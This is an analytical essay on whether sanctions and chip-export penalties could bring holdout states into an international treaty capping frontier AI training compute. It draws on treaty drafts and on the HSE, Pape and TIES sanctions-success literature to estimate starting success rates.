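# Would Trade Penalties Bring Holdout States into a Limit on Frontier AI Computing? What the Sanctions Record Predicts

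## Compute limits, holdout states and the trade penalties proposed for them

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI system, or on the size of the chip clusters a state may run without supervision. During training, developers build a system's abilities by adjusting billions of internal numbers using large amounts of data. The scale of training is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. Several groups of researchers, many of whom fear that AI far more capable than humans could cause a catastrophe, have drafted international agreements based on such a ceiling, but none is in force.

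Any agreement to limit frontier AI computing has to deal with states that refuse. If the cautious countries stop and one other country carries on, the cautious countries give up their lead and the danger remains. One common proposal is a trade penalty, under which a state that refuses to join, or that joins and does not comply (a *holdout*), loses access to chips, markets or finance. Nobody has tried this for AI. The best evidence on whether it would work comes from economic sanctions that governments imposed for other reasons, so every estimate for AI is a projection that has to account for what the penalties are, whom they would hit and what they are for.

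### Why chips are the lever

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting computation because an inspector can count it in advance. It explains that a treaty would ideally limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, and a rule that applied only afterwards would come too late. The paper is a full treaty text with commentary from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to work on superintelligence.

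Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few firms can make. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the fast memory that the processors need. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59. A handful of governments could cut off the supply if they agreed to. China is the most important exception because it has an emerging chip industry of its own.

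Large clusters are also hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (the usual unit for comparing AI hardware). Smaller sites may escape detection. They report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the stock, in a search confined to large facilities. Detection gets harder over time because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this computation falls by a factor of three each year, and at that rate a ceiling would have to fall 27-fold in three years to hold abilities where they were. Their draft restricts some AI research for this reason.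 Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the threshold falls, finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement that fails first.

### The penalties in the drafts

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance reporting and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility.

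Sixteen H100s running at half their peak rate perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A cheat who stayed just under the cluster cap could slip into the monitored band, but would take impractically long to reach the banned one.

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10^24. In 2024, Belfield described 10^26, a hundred times the ceiling, as the emerging standard for extra regulatory scrutiny. A country with an AI industry would be giving up training runs that its firms already do, and a penalty for staying out has to outweigh that loss.

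Non-members face penalties from the start, without being accused of a violation. The draft sets a presumption of denial for members' sales of AI chips, and the machines that make them, to non-members, and requires authorisation for sales of other advanced chips. Members could also stop non-members from renting chips over the cloud or using AI models remotely. In a later post about states that stay outside, MIRI adds import bans on those states' AI services and restrictions on raw materials for their AI supply chain. It also proposes inducements, including supervised use of the coalition's computing clusters and help with costs for poorer members.

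A member that breaks the rules faces a slower process, because an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, must first determine that a violation took place. The Council may then demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should come before any protective action.

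The clauses on sanctions do not specify which goods to restrict, how large a cost to impose or when to lift the measures. Council decisions also need consensus, which implies that the Council could not call for sanctions against the United States or China without that country's consent. Scher and colleagues cite many precedents but acknowledge that these show such mechanisms are feasible without guaranteeing that they work. They still expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, and the sanctions record is a way to test that expectation.

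One proposal is written for middle powers, states that can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone, and does not assume that either superpower joins at first. It takes effect once its members account for at least 20 per cent of world GDP and at least 20 per cent of world population, a threshold meant to be high enough to put pressure on the superpowers and low enough to reach without them. Members then impose export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of non-members' AI services.

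Beyond this baseline, the penalties escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. Each step responds to a more dangerous kind of AI research outside the verification system. Members impose the penalties together, so that any retaliation falls on all of them. In extreme cases the proposal recognises a right of self-defence. At activation, though, up to four-fifths of the world economy could still be outside the membership and free to trade with the target. The drafters also concede that a superpower might accept even full isolation for a chance at total victory if it believed superintelligence was within reach.

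Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is much narrower. It is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to states outside the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A new international AI agency would write safeguards for frontier AI, and members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met them. Ordinary trade would continue, and a country that had been cut off could buy the chips again once it met the safeguards.

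Belfield thinks the scheme needs only a small group of suppliers (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), and that stockpiling offers little protection because chips go out of date within years or even months. Belfield lists as likely drawbacks smuggling, excluded states trying harder to make their own chips, further tension with China, and resentment of a club that decides who may have a powerful technology. Large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might chafe at the scheme.

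Chip denial is less common in this literature than these examples suggest. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include export controls on AI chips and one restricts outsiders' access to cloud computing. Their comparison covers only technical measures, so it leaves out sanctions. Even so, drafters seem to have put most of their effort into monitoring the chips of states that have already agreed.

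### Joining and complying

These clauses are meant both to get states to join and to get members to comply. Joining requires a state that has promised nothing to admit inspectors, register its chips and forbid some of its firms' work, while complying requires a member to do what it has already promised. Refusal to join is public, but cheating is usually secret, so penalizing it depends on detection and on some agreed finding of fact.

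Joining a treaty and complying with it are separate demands, and a state can meet one without the other. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors; Scher and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for chips. North Korea was a party, left, and built nuclear weapons. A member may also use its time inside an agreement to prepare for leaving. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state would spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large clusters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data-centre build so far, so that members could respond before an outsider overtook them.

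Finke also doubts that material pressure would do much to constrain the strongest members. The paper pessimistically assumes that no state can switch off another's chips. Great powers would then face only minor material constraints and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

The drafts differ in what triggers a penalty. Scher and colleagues would withhold chips from every non-member, even one whose AI work is harmless. Their treaty articles provide for sanctions against proven violators and anyone credibly heading towards superintelligence, and the paper also allows for sanctions on reluctant states where inducements to join are not enough. Under the middle-powers ladder, a non-member doing no dangerous research would face only the baseline trade restrictions. Belfield's scheme would deny chips both to countries that never accepted safeguards and to countries that breached them.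 A forecast has to specify which demand it covers, since a government may find it far easier to stop one training project than to accept permanent inspection.

### Coercion, denial and deterrence

Coercion means harming a target, or threatening to, so that it chooses to change its policy. Denial means withholding the goods it needs to carry that policy out. A penalty can also deter other states from following the holdout.

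Each purpose has its own test of success. Coercion works if the holdout signs or stops the forbidden training. Denial works if the holdout's training runs are smaller or later than they would otherwise have been, even if its government stays defiant. Deterrence works if the unwanted act never happens, so its successes are very hard to find in the historical record.

The political scientist Robert Pape, a prominent sceptic about sanctions, divides economic pressure along similar lines. He keeps the term *economic sanctions* for cuts in trade that lower a target's overall welfare in order to change its political behaviour. In a *trade war*, a state uses the same instruments to win better terms of trade. *Economic warfare* aims to weaken the target's economy and thereby its military capability. The classification determines which past cases count as evidence, which is one reason scholars disagree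 over how often sanctions succeed. A tariff threat that won a better trade deal is weak evidence about whether a government would give up a technology it considers vital to its security. An embargo that slowed a rival's weapons programme achieved its aim even if the rival never gave in.

The table applies both sets of terms to the proposed measures. The sorting is interpretive, because the drafts seldom separate the purposes themselves.

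| Measure | Where it appears | Demand | Main purpose | Pape's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to sell AI chips | Scher and colleagues; Belfield; middle-powers proposal | Join (for Belfield, also comply) | Denial, with some coercion | Economic warfare (the closest match) |
| Import bans on AI services | MIRI; middle-powers proposal | Join | Coercion, and protection of members' firms | Sanction, with a trade-war element |
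| Sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans | Scher and colleagues | Join, comply, or stop dangerous work | Coercion | Sanction |
| Ladder up to full isolation | Middle-powers proposal | Stop dangerous work | Deterrence, then coercion | Sanction |

Chip denial is the only trade measure here that directly limits a country's ability to train AI models. A country that loses its oil revenue or its access to foreign banks can still run the chips it owns, so broad sanctions work only if its government chooses to comply. Chip denial can also coerce, because countries that join get legal access to chips. Over time the two purposes conflict, because coercion needs a believable promise to lift the penalty, while denial works best if the penalty stays. A target that expects permanent denial also has a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeded, the penalty would no longer limit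 its computing or give it a reason to join. Belfield replied in 2024 that self-sufficiency was years if not decades away, a claim that can be tested against the effects of existing chip controls on China.

Deterrence depends on other states knowing the penalties beforehand. The middle-powers proposal therefore sets its escalating penalties in advance. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that a treaty should state explicitly that military force is the last resort, which other treaties tend to leave unsaid.

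### Where governments stand

Governments have not come near an agreement of this kind. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese State Council calls the AI Dialogue. It would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China described the talks as an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

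The November agenda was similarly modest. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent lists its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and warning each other of serious incidents. After the leaders met in China that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement records this.

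These commitments do not include a ceiling on training, and Trump has declared himself against "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Some American politicians want much more; Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether, even with the political will, states could verify a limit and would accept the monitoring that verification requires. Washington still restricts China's access to high-end chips, though it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore needs a country currently subject to chip restrictions to serve as a founding enforcer.

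## Taking a starting success rate from the sanctions datasets

A forecaster can start with the share of past sanctions that succeeded, then adjust it for the details of the case. Scholars have put that share at both 34 per cent and under 5 per cent. Both figures come from the same list of cases, and they differ mostly because scholars disagree over what counts as a success.

### How the HSE score works

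The higher figure comes from the HSE dataset, a case collection that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott began in the 1980s. Its third edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 174 episodes, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador in 2000. Some episodes had several targets, phases or aims, so the dataset has 204 observations.

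*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* gives each observation two marks from 1 to 4. The first, the policy result, measures how far the sender got what it wanted: 1 is failure, 2 is an unclear but possibly positive outcome, 3 means the sender partly reached its goal, and 4 means it largely or entirely reached it. The second measures what the sanctions contributed: 1 means they made things worse, 2 means they did little or nothing, 3 means their contribution was substantial, and 4 means it was decisive. The two marks are multiplied to give a score from 1 to 16, and a score of 9 or more counts as a success.

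Each mark goes no higher than 4, so a case needs at least a 3 on both to reach the 9 that counts as a success. If a sender got everything it wanted but its sanctions helped little, the case scores 4 × 2 = 8 and counts as a failure. The end of apartheid in South Africa appears in the data as both a failure and a success. The United Nations campaign that began in 1962 scores 8, while the American and Commonwealth sanctions that began in 1985 score 12.

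Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that their scores involve a good deal of subjective judgement, and they rely on earlier scholars' conclusions about each case. They also warn against reading too much into a score of 9, which means only that the sender partly achieved its goal and that sanctions helped.

The table below gives their results by goal. The column on goals reached counts every observation in the book's case tables with a policy result of 3 or 4, regardless of how much the sanctions contributed. The last column gives the rates from the 1990 second edition.

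| Sender's goal | Observations | Goal at least partly reached | Scored as success | Second-edition success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 24 (56%) | 22 (51%) | 33% |
| Regime change | 80 | 47 (59%) | 25 (31%) | 52% |
| Disrupting a military adventure | 19 | 13 (68%) | 4 (21%) | 33% |
| Impairing military potential | 29 | 11 (38%) | 9 (31%) | 20% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 16 (48%) | 10 (30%) | 25% |
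| All | 204 | 111 (54%) | 70 (34%) | 34% |

Senders got at least part of what they wanted in 54 per cent of observations, but sanctions got credit for the result in only 34 per cent. The gap is widest for military adventures, where senders reached their goal more often than in any other group but sanctions rarely got the credit. A forecaster should use the higher rate to estimate whether a holdout will eventually join for any reason, and the lower rate to estimate whether a trade penalty will bring it in.

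The overall success rate is 34 per cent in both editions, but the rate for modest changes rose from 33 to 51 per cent, and the rate for regime change fell from 52 to 31. The later edition added cases, moved others between groups and widened the regime-change category, which used to cover only attempts to destabilise a government and now includes pressure to hold elections. Rates for single goals therefore depend heavily on how the cases are sorted.

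Counting some cases more than once also adds some noise. Libya's change of course under Muammar Gadhafi accounts for three of the 70 successes, one each for modest change, military impairment and regime change, although Gadhafi was still in power when the book came out.

### Pape's recount

Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) re-examines the second edition, which covers 115 cases and counts 40 of them as successes. Pape distinguishes sanctions from trade wars and economic warfare. He credits sanctions with a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions before the target conceded, and there is no more credible explanation for the concession.

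The last condition rules out the most cases, because many senders also used force. Where the sender conquered the target, Pape credits the conquest, since a government that held out until its defeat had evidently not yielded to economic pressure. Where a sender combined sanctions with military threats, he credits the threat if the target conceded long after the sanctions began and soon after the threat, unless the target's leaders credibly said otherwise.

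On these rules, force decided 18 of the 40 successes. Six were military defeats, seven were retreats from superior force, and five were foreign-backed coups or assassinations. Indian troops took Hyderabad in four days in 1948. Biafra, the breakaway region of Nigeria, fell to 200,000 Nigerian soldiers after two and a half years of war. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, died in a coup after American officials had assured the plotters that Washington would recognise the new regime.

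Pape finds no meaningful concession in eight more cases. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 ended without a change in American or Dutch policy towards Israel. India had already chosen the farm policies that the United States demanded in 1965. Iran released its American hostages only after Washington agreed to freeze the shah's assets and stop American firms from making claims against Iran. Pape regards this as successful blackmail by the supposed target.

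Six others were commercial disputes. Four were about compensation for property that a government had expropriated, one was about the price of Chilean copper, and one was about the volume of Soviet trade with Finland. Pape leaves three cases undecided. In one, the Netherlands faced the loss of American Marshall Plan aid at about the time it concluded that it could not defeat the insurgents in Indonesia. Either reason would probably have been enough to make it concede.

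That leaves five successes. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933. Canada kept its embassy to Israel in Tel Aviv in 1979. El Salvador agreed in 1987 not to free three men convicted of murdering Americans. South Korea cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, and Nepal agreed to consult India on defence after India partly closed their border. Pape calls the first three trivial. He accepts the South Korean case only because he lacks firm documentation of any other explanation, and he thinks Nepal's retreat was mainly a by-product of a democratic uprising.

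Five successes in 115 cases is 4 per cent. Pape also thinks that 30 of the 115 do not belong in the list, because they were wartime economic disruption, trade disputes, embargoes on strategic goods or repeats. Without them the rate is 5 in 85, or 6 per cent, and it rises to 9 per cent if the three undecided cases count as successes. The 115 seems to exclude the five repeats already, so the number of valid cases may be 90 rather than 85, but the rate would still be 6 per cent.

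However, Pape re-examined the 40 claimed successes but did not apply the same scrutiny to the 75 claimed failures, so his procedure could only lower the success count. If Hufbauer and colleagues had wrongly scored a success as an 8, he would not have found the error.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Pape's 35 objections are of different sorts, and they matter in different ways to a forecast.

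Whether the six trade disputes belong in the count depends on how sanctions are defined. Everyone agrees, for example, that the United States wanted compensation from Peru. Hufbauer and his co-authors exclude ordinary commercial negotiations but kept expropriations because, in their view, larger political quarrels lay behind them. Pape thinks such quarrels lie behind nearly every trade negotiation. Readmitting all six cases would add only four successes to his total, because he judges the other two to be failures.

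The disputes over the eight cases without concessions are mostly about what happened. The sharpest is over Taiwan. Hufbauer and colleagues give the American pressure on its nuclear programme in 1976 the maximum score of 16, while Pape reports that Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel and then carried on. Better archives could settle that disagreement, but they could not fully settle whether a partial concession deserves credit, as when President Nasser of Egypt toned down his attacks on the United States for a while and then resumed them.

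Some of the 18 cases of force involve disagreements over the historical record. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to block the credit that Britain needed to defend the pound, and Hufbauer and colleagues score Britain's withdrawal as a success for that threat. Pape attributes the withdrawal to a Soviet nuclear threat, and cites evidence from the time that the prime minister, Anthony Eden, feared a general nuclear war. In the Greek case of 1925, Pape says that the League of Nations rejected sanctions and sent a naval demonstration instead.

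More often, the two sides could agree on every event and still score the case differently. White rule in Rhodesia ended in 1979 after fourteen years of sanctions and a guerrilla war. Pape finds that sanctions had little effect on the economy for the first decade, and that the government sought a settlement only after the guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese arms. Sanctions could still have contributed substantially, which is all the HSE score requires.

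Elliott argued in her 1998 reply that Pape had mistaken the main aim of the work, which was to establish whether and how sanctions contributed to the outcomes that senders wanted. Pape had asked whether sanctions caused those outcomes. He stood by his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998), and neither side changed its position much afterwards. In the third edition's case tables, 37 of the 40 successes Pape disputed still score 9 or more. The exceptions are Hyderabad, Brazil in 1977 and Tunisia in 1964.

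If Pape changed only his definition of success, to include cases in which sanctions helped military force work, his count would rise from 5 to 23 of 115, or 20 per cent. Adding the trade disputes and the undecided cases would raise it to 28 per cent. The rest of the gap to the original figure comes from the eight cases in which he judged that the target did not really give way.

Which of the two standards suits a compute limit depends on the treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues backs its sanctions with cyber sabotage and military strikes, so a record of sanctions that worked alongside force is relevant to it. Belfield's agreement would rely on withholding chips, with no other threat against the holdout, so a forecast for it needs something closer to Pape's test.

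Pape's definition of a sanction also only partly fits chip denial. He excludes strategic embargoes, which withhold specific critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in an adversary's military capabilities, because they are not conditional on anything the target does. Chip denial is meant partly to work in that way, so his 6 per cent applies only to its use as coercion and does not measure whether it would slow the holdout down.

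### How much the pattern behind the rates can bear

Hufbauer and colleagues also use their data to give advice, such as setting modest goals and acting quickly. Drury's (1998) *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* tested the advice in the second edition with ordered logit, a regression method for outcomes that fall into ranked grades. Most of the relationships behind the recommendations were statistically insignificant. Two held only under certain conditions. Cooperation among senders lowered the chance of success only when no international organisation took part, and states trying to subvert the sanctions succeeded only when the target had depended on the sender for its imports.

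Drury's criticism applies to the adjustments a forecaster makes to the 34 per cent starting rate, not to the rate itself, and the third edition partly supports it. Its statistical appendix, by the economist Dean DeRosa, applies a simpler yes-or-no version of the same method to 184 observations. Few variables are statistically significant, and the most prominent are the size of the goal, the cost to the target and the target's degree of democracy. All the variables together explain no more than about a quarter of the difference between successes and failures. A forecaster should therefore be slow to move far from the starting rate because of any single feature of a case.

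Holding other factors constant, an observation with a modest goal has about four times the odds of scoring as a success. Critics had objected that multiplying in a judgement about the contribution of sanctions distorts the statistics, so DeRosa also ran the regression on each mark separately. A modest goal strongly predicts a high mark for contribution but has no detectable effect on whether the sender got what it wanted. The apparent advantage of small demands therefore rests largely on the more subjective of the two marks.

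This pattern has at least two possible explanations. Sanctions may actually have more effect in small disputes, where nothing else is going on. Or scholars may find it easier to credit sanctions when no war, coup or revolution could also explain the outcome. The data cannot separate these explanations, so a forecaster has reason to be more suspicious of the 51 per cent success rate for modest goals than the size of its lead suggests.

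### Why TIES and GSDB give different rates

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset is much larger. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) lists 1,412 cases in the updated version. The team searched news archives and indexes for words such as "embargo" and "asset freeze", wrote a summary of each candidate case, and coded the cases from these summaries. Each case has one target, so the same demand made of two countries counts as two cases.

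Morgan and colleagues built TIES to fix a problem with earlier work. Most early studies looked at single episodes that were famous because they had dragged on without success. Even a broad list of imposed sanctions can mislead, because a target that expects to be hurt may give way before the sender acts. TIES therefore also includes threats. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of its cases and only threatened them in the other 567, or 40 per cent. The HSE data contain 11 observations, about 5 per cent, in which the sender made a threat and never carried it out.

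TIES also includes 672 trade disputes. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that many scholars think these differ fundamentally from disputes over security or human rights, and they point out that any user can remove them. Removing them can change the success rate considerably. If, for illustration, sanctions worked in half of trade disputes and in 30 per cent of the rest, the combined rate would be about 40 per cent, which is not the rate for either group.

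A compute limit belongs with the 740 cases that are not about trade, because its trade penalties would pressure states to limit AI computing, not to change their trade policies.

The outcome codes differ as well. For each case, Morgan and colleagues record whether the target partly or completely acquiesced, the two sides negotiated a settlement, the sender backed down, or the dispute reached a stalemate, and whether this happened before or after sanctions began. A success rate from TIES will therefore be higher if the user counts negotiated settlements as successes than if only acquiescence counts. The codes cover who gave way and when, so a target that yielded mainly for other reasons can still appear as having acquiesced. In HSE, that case would get a lower score for the sanctions' contribution to the outcome.

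Counting threats can raise the success rate by including targets that gave way early, but it can also lower the rate by including empty threats. Morgan and colleagues close a case if they find no further mention of a threat for a year, so threats that nobody meant to carry out remain in the denominator. A TIES rate is therefore a poor substitute for the HSE rate, though TIES is a good source on threats in particular.

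The Global Sanctions Data Base (GSDB) pairs each sender's stated aims with the outcome, so a success rate built on it measures whether senders got what they publicly asked for. The nearest equivalent in the HSE data is the policy result on its own, which gives a success rate of 54 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the full score. We should therefore expect a GSDB rate to differ from the 34 per cent HSE rate even if sanctions have been equally effective.

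Relying on stated aims also has a drawback, because senders do not always announce what they want. Hufbauer and colleagues note that governments trying to topple a foreign leader usually hide that goal, and that aims shift during long disputes. This would matter less for a compute limit, because the demand would be written in the treaty.

TIES is the better source on threats, and the GSDB is better for events since the older datasets end. The HSE data are still the best source for a starting success rate for a compute limit, because HSE is the only one of the three whose headline score combines the outcome with a judgement of whether sanctions helped produce it.

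### Which goal a compute limit resembles

The HSE success rate is 51 per cent for modest policy changes and about 30 per cent for each of the two most plausible alternative categories, so the choice of category changes the forecast more than most later adjustments could.

A compute limit could be considered a modest demand, because it concerns one technology and does not ask anyone to leave office or give up territory. The second edition used nuclear non-proliferation, the closest parallel in the sanctions record, as an example of a modest change. If stopping a weapons programme is modest, a ceiling on training runs seems modest too.

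But in the third edition the authors changed this, reserving the label for demands that do not threaten the target's government or its military capabilities. They moved the nuclear cases into the group on impairing military potential, with the world wars and the Cold War embargoes. Two of their other rules also favor putting cases in the more difficult categories. When an episode has several aims, they prefer to classify it by the most difficult. And when the target takes an issue more seriously than the sender does, they may treat the goal as major even if it looks small to the sender.

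All of this applies to a compute limit, at least for a state with an advanced AI industry. Its government would have to admit permanent inspectors and stop work it may regard as vital to its security.

Using the older classification makes little difference to the starting rate. The second edition counted the nuclear cases as modest changes, and its success rate for that category was 33 per cent. The third edition's rate for modest changes is 51 per cent, but it excludes the nuclear cases, most of which were failures, so it doesn't cover cases like a compute limit. The third edition's rate for the category that includes the nuclear cases is 31 per cent.

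That leaves two candidates: military impairment, with 9 successes in 29 observations, and other major policy changes, with 10 in 33. Hufbauer and colleagues group them together as "high policy goals", with 19 successes in 62, or 31 per cent. A compute limit has features of both, since it would restrain a capability with military uses and require a lasting change in how a state governs an industry. The two rates are so close that the forecast does not depend on which one is used.

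The exception is a state with no large data centres and no plans to build any. It would give up little by signing, and its military would lose nothing it has, so the modest category is defensible. Even then, the episodes behind the 51 per cent are mostly narrow disputes over matters such as prisoners or expropriated property, and few resemble a demand to accept permanent inspections.

### How far the starting rate can be trusted

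The sample is small, with 19 successes in 62 observations, and the individual groups are smaller still. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. For other major policy changes, with 10 successes in 33 observations, that range is roughly 17 to 47 per cent, so sanctions aimed at such changes might work one time in six or nearly half the time.

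The table applies the Wilson method, which suits small samples, to several ways of counting. The rows on military or covert action and on goals fully reached are new counts from the case tables of Hufbauer and colleagues.

| What counts | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All HSE observations | 70 of 204 | 34% | 28–41% |
| High policy goals | 19 of 62 | 31% | 21–43% |
| High policy goals, no military or covert action by the sender | 8 of 31 | 26% | 14–43% |
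| High policy goals, goal largely or entirely reached | 11 of 62 | 18% | 10–29% |
| Pape's recount, all goals | 5 of 85 | 6% | 3–13% |

The row without military or covert action partly addresses Pape's objection. Hufbauer and colleagues flag every case in which the sender also used covert operations, shows of force or war. Dropping those cases and recounting with their own scores lowers the success rate only from 31 to 26 per cent. The flags do not cover force by third parties, such as the Indonesian insurgents who were fighting the Dutch.

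The overall drop is small, but the two groups differ greatly. Without force, sanctions did rather better on other major policy changes, with 6 successes in 16, but much worse on military impairment, with 2 in 15. Both military successes were against American allies in the 1970s, South Korea and Taiwan, and Pape disputes the Taiwan case. The other seven successes in the military group came with armed or covert pressure, four of them in the world wars or the Falklands war. If a holdout regards AI primarily as a military asset, 2 in 15 is arguably the better starting point, although its interval runs from 4 to 38 per cent.

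Partial success may be worth less under a compute limit than in many other disputes. A state that signs the treaty but keeps one large undeclared cluster may have conceded very little, because hidden clusters are what the treaty exists to prevent. If only cases in which the sender largely or entirely reached its goal count as successes, the rate for high policy goals falls to 18 per cent. Also excluding cases that involved force or covert action leaves 3 successes in 31 cases. Success can be short-lived, too. North Korea's first nuclear dispute with the United States and the United Nations scores a 9, but the second, which began in 2002, scores a 1.

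These intervals understate the real uncertainty. The calculation assumes that the observations are independent draws from one stable process, but the HSE tables list some disputes more than once and span nine decades. It also assumes that every case was scored correctly, and the dispute between Pape and Elliott shows how far two careful readings of the same case can differ. The data mostly omit targets that gave way before sanctions began, so the true success rate is probably higher than the one counted.

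A reasonable starting success rate for a compute limit is about 30 per cent, though anything from 15 to 45 per cent is hard to rule out. This rate is a projection from disputes over weapons, territory and foreign policy, and it is the estimated chance that penalties contribute to at least a partial concession. For full and lasting compliance from a state that faces no threat of force, the record supports a rate nearer 10 per cent.

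## Counting the threats that worked before sanctions were imposed

The starting rate of about 30 per cent comes almost entirely from sanctions that governments imposed. A compute-limit treaty would announce its penalties before any state had refused to join, and some states might sign just to avoid them. A count of imposed sanctions misses those states, so the 30 per cent may be too low.

### Why the stubborn cases remain

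Suppose one government threatens to cut off trade unless another changes a policy. The target compares the value of the policy with the cost of losing the trade. If the trade matters more, the target does better to give way at once than to suffer the sanctions and give up the policy later. If the policy matters more, the target refuses, and the sender has to carry out the threat or drop it. Because of this selection effect, most targets that suffer sanctions are ones that sanctions were unlikely to move.

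An invented example shows how much counting successful threats could matter. A sender threatens 100 targets with sanctions. Forty yield to the threat, and the sender imposes sanctions on the other 60. Twelve of those yield later. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions finds 12 successes in 60, or 20 per cent. But the policy of threatening sanctions and following through has changed the behaviour of 52 of the 100 targets.

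The idea comes from game theory. Drezner's "The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion" (2003, *International Organization*) starts with a case where both sides know everything about each other and can split the disputed issue however they like. Sanctions then never happen, because the sender makes only threats that will work and the target always yields to them. Since governments do impose sanctions, theorists have tried to explain why. Smith (1996) and Morgan and Miers (1999) assume that the sender does not know how determined the target is. Lacy and Niou (2000) assume that the target is also unsure about the sender. Drezner's own earlier model does not include this uncertainty. It assumes an all-or-nothing demand between two states that expect further disputes, so each fears that conceding now will weaken it later. This fairly describes a dispute over computing power between the United States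 and China. In all these models, most sanctions that would succeed do so as threats, before they are imposed.

Morgan and Miers's model also shows how little the record of imposed sanctions may reveal. It has tough targets, which never yield, and weak ones, which would rather yield than suffer lasting sanctions. A weak target is tempted to hold out anyway, in the hope that the sender will mistake it for a tough one and give up. In equilibrium, weak targets hold out just often enough to make the sender indifferent between imposing sanctions and backing down. Let *σ* be what the sender gains by winning, *C* what lasting sanctions would cost it, and *β* the fraction of that cost it pays if the target gives in quickly. The chance that a target which has held out is weak is then

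*C* / (*σ* + (1 − *β*)*C*).

Only weak targets yield to imposed sanctions, so the success rate of imposed sanctions is the share of weak targets among those that held out against the threat. If lasting sanctions would cost the sender a quarter of what it hopes to gain, and brief ones almost nothing, the rate is 20 per cent, as in the invented example. It does not depend on the proportion of weak targets among all those threatened. With 52 weak targets in 100, 40 yield to the threat and 12 hold out alongside the 48 tough ones. With 76, 70 yield and 6 hold out alongside the 24 tough ones, so the success rate is still 20 per cent. If the model is right, and there are enough weak targets to make sanctions worth imposing, the success rate of imposed sanctions cannot be used to estimate how many states would yield to a threat.

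### What two sets of threats show

Testing this requires a record of threats that senders never carried out, which is hard to get for security disputes because both governments often prefer to keep such threats quiet. Drezner therefore used American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection, where the law requires officials to threaten sanctions through a formal procedure. Earlier researchers had collected 195 of these disputes, all from the mid-1970s onwards. Drezner counted a concession as significant only if the target did what it had promised.

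The United States threatened sanctions without imposing them in 135 of the 195 disputes, or 69 per cent. Targets made significant concessions in 67 per cent of those, compared with 42 per cent of the disputes in which it imposed sanctions. The gap varies by subject. In environmental disputes the rates were 92 and 53 per cent, and in labour disputes 58 per cent and zero, though the United States imposed sanctions in only seven labour disputes. In trade disputes they were 56 and 33 per cent, a difference that is not quite statistically significant even by a lenient test.

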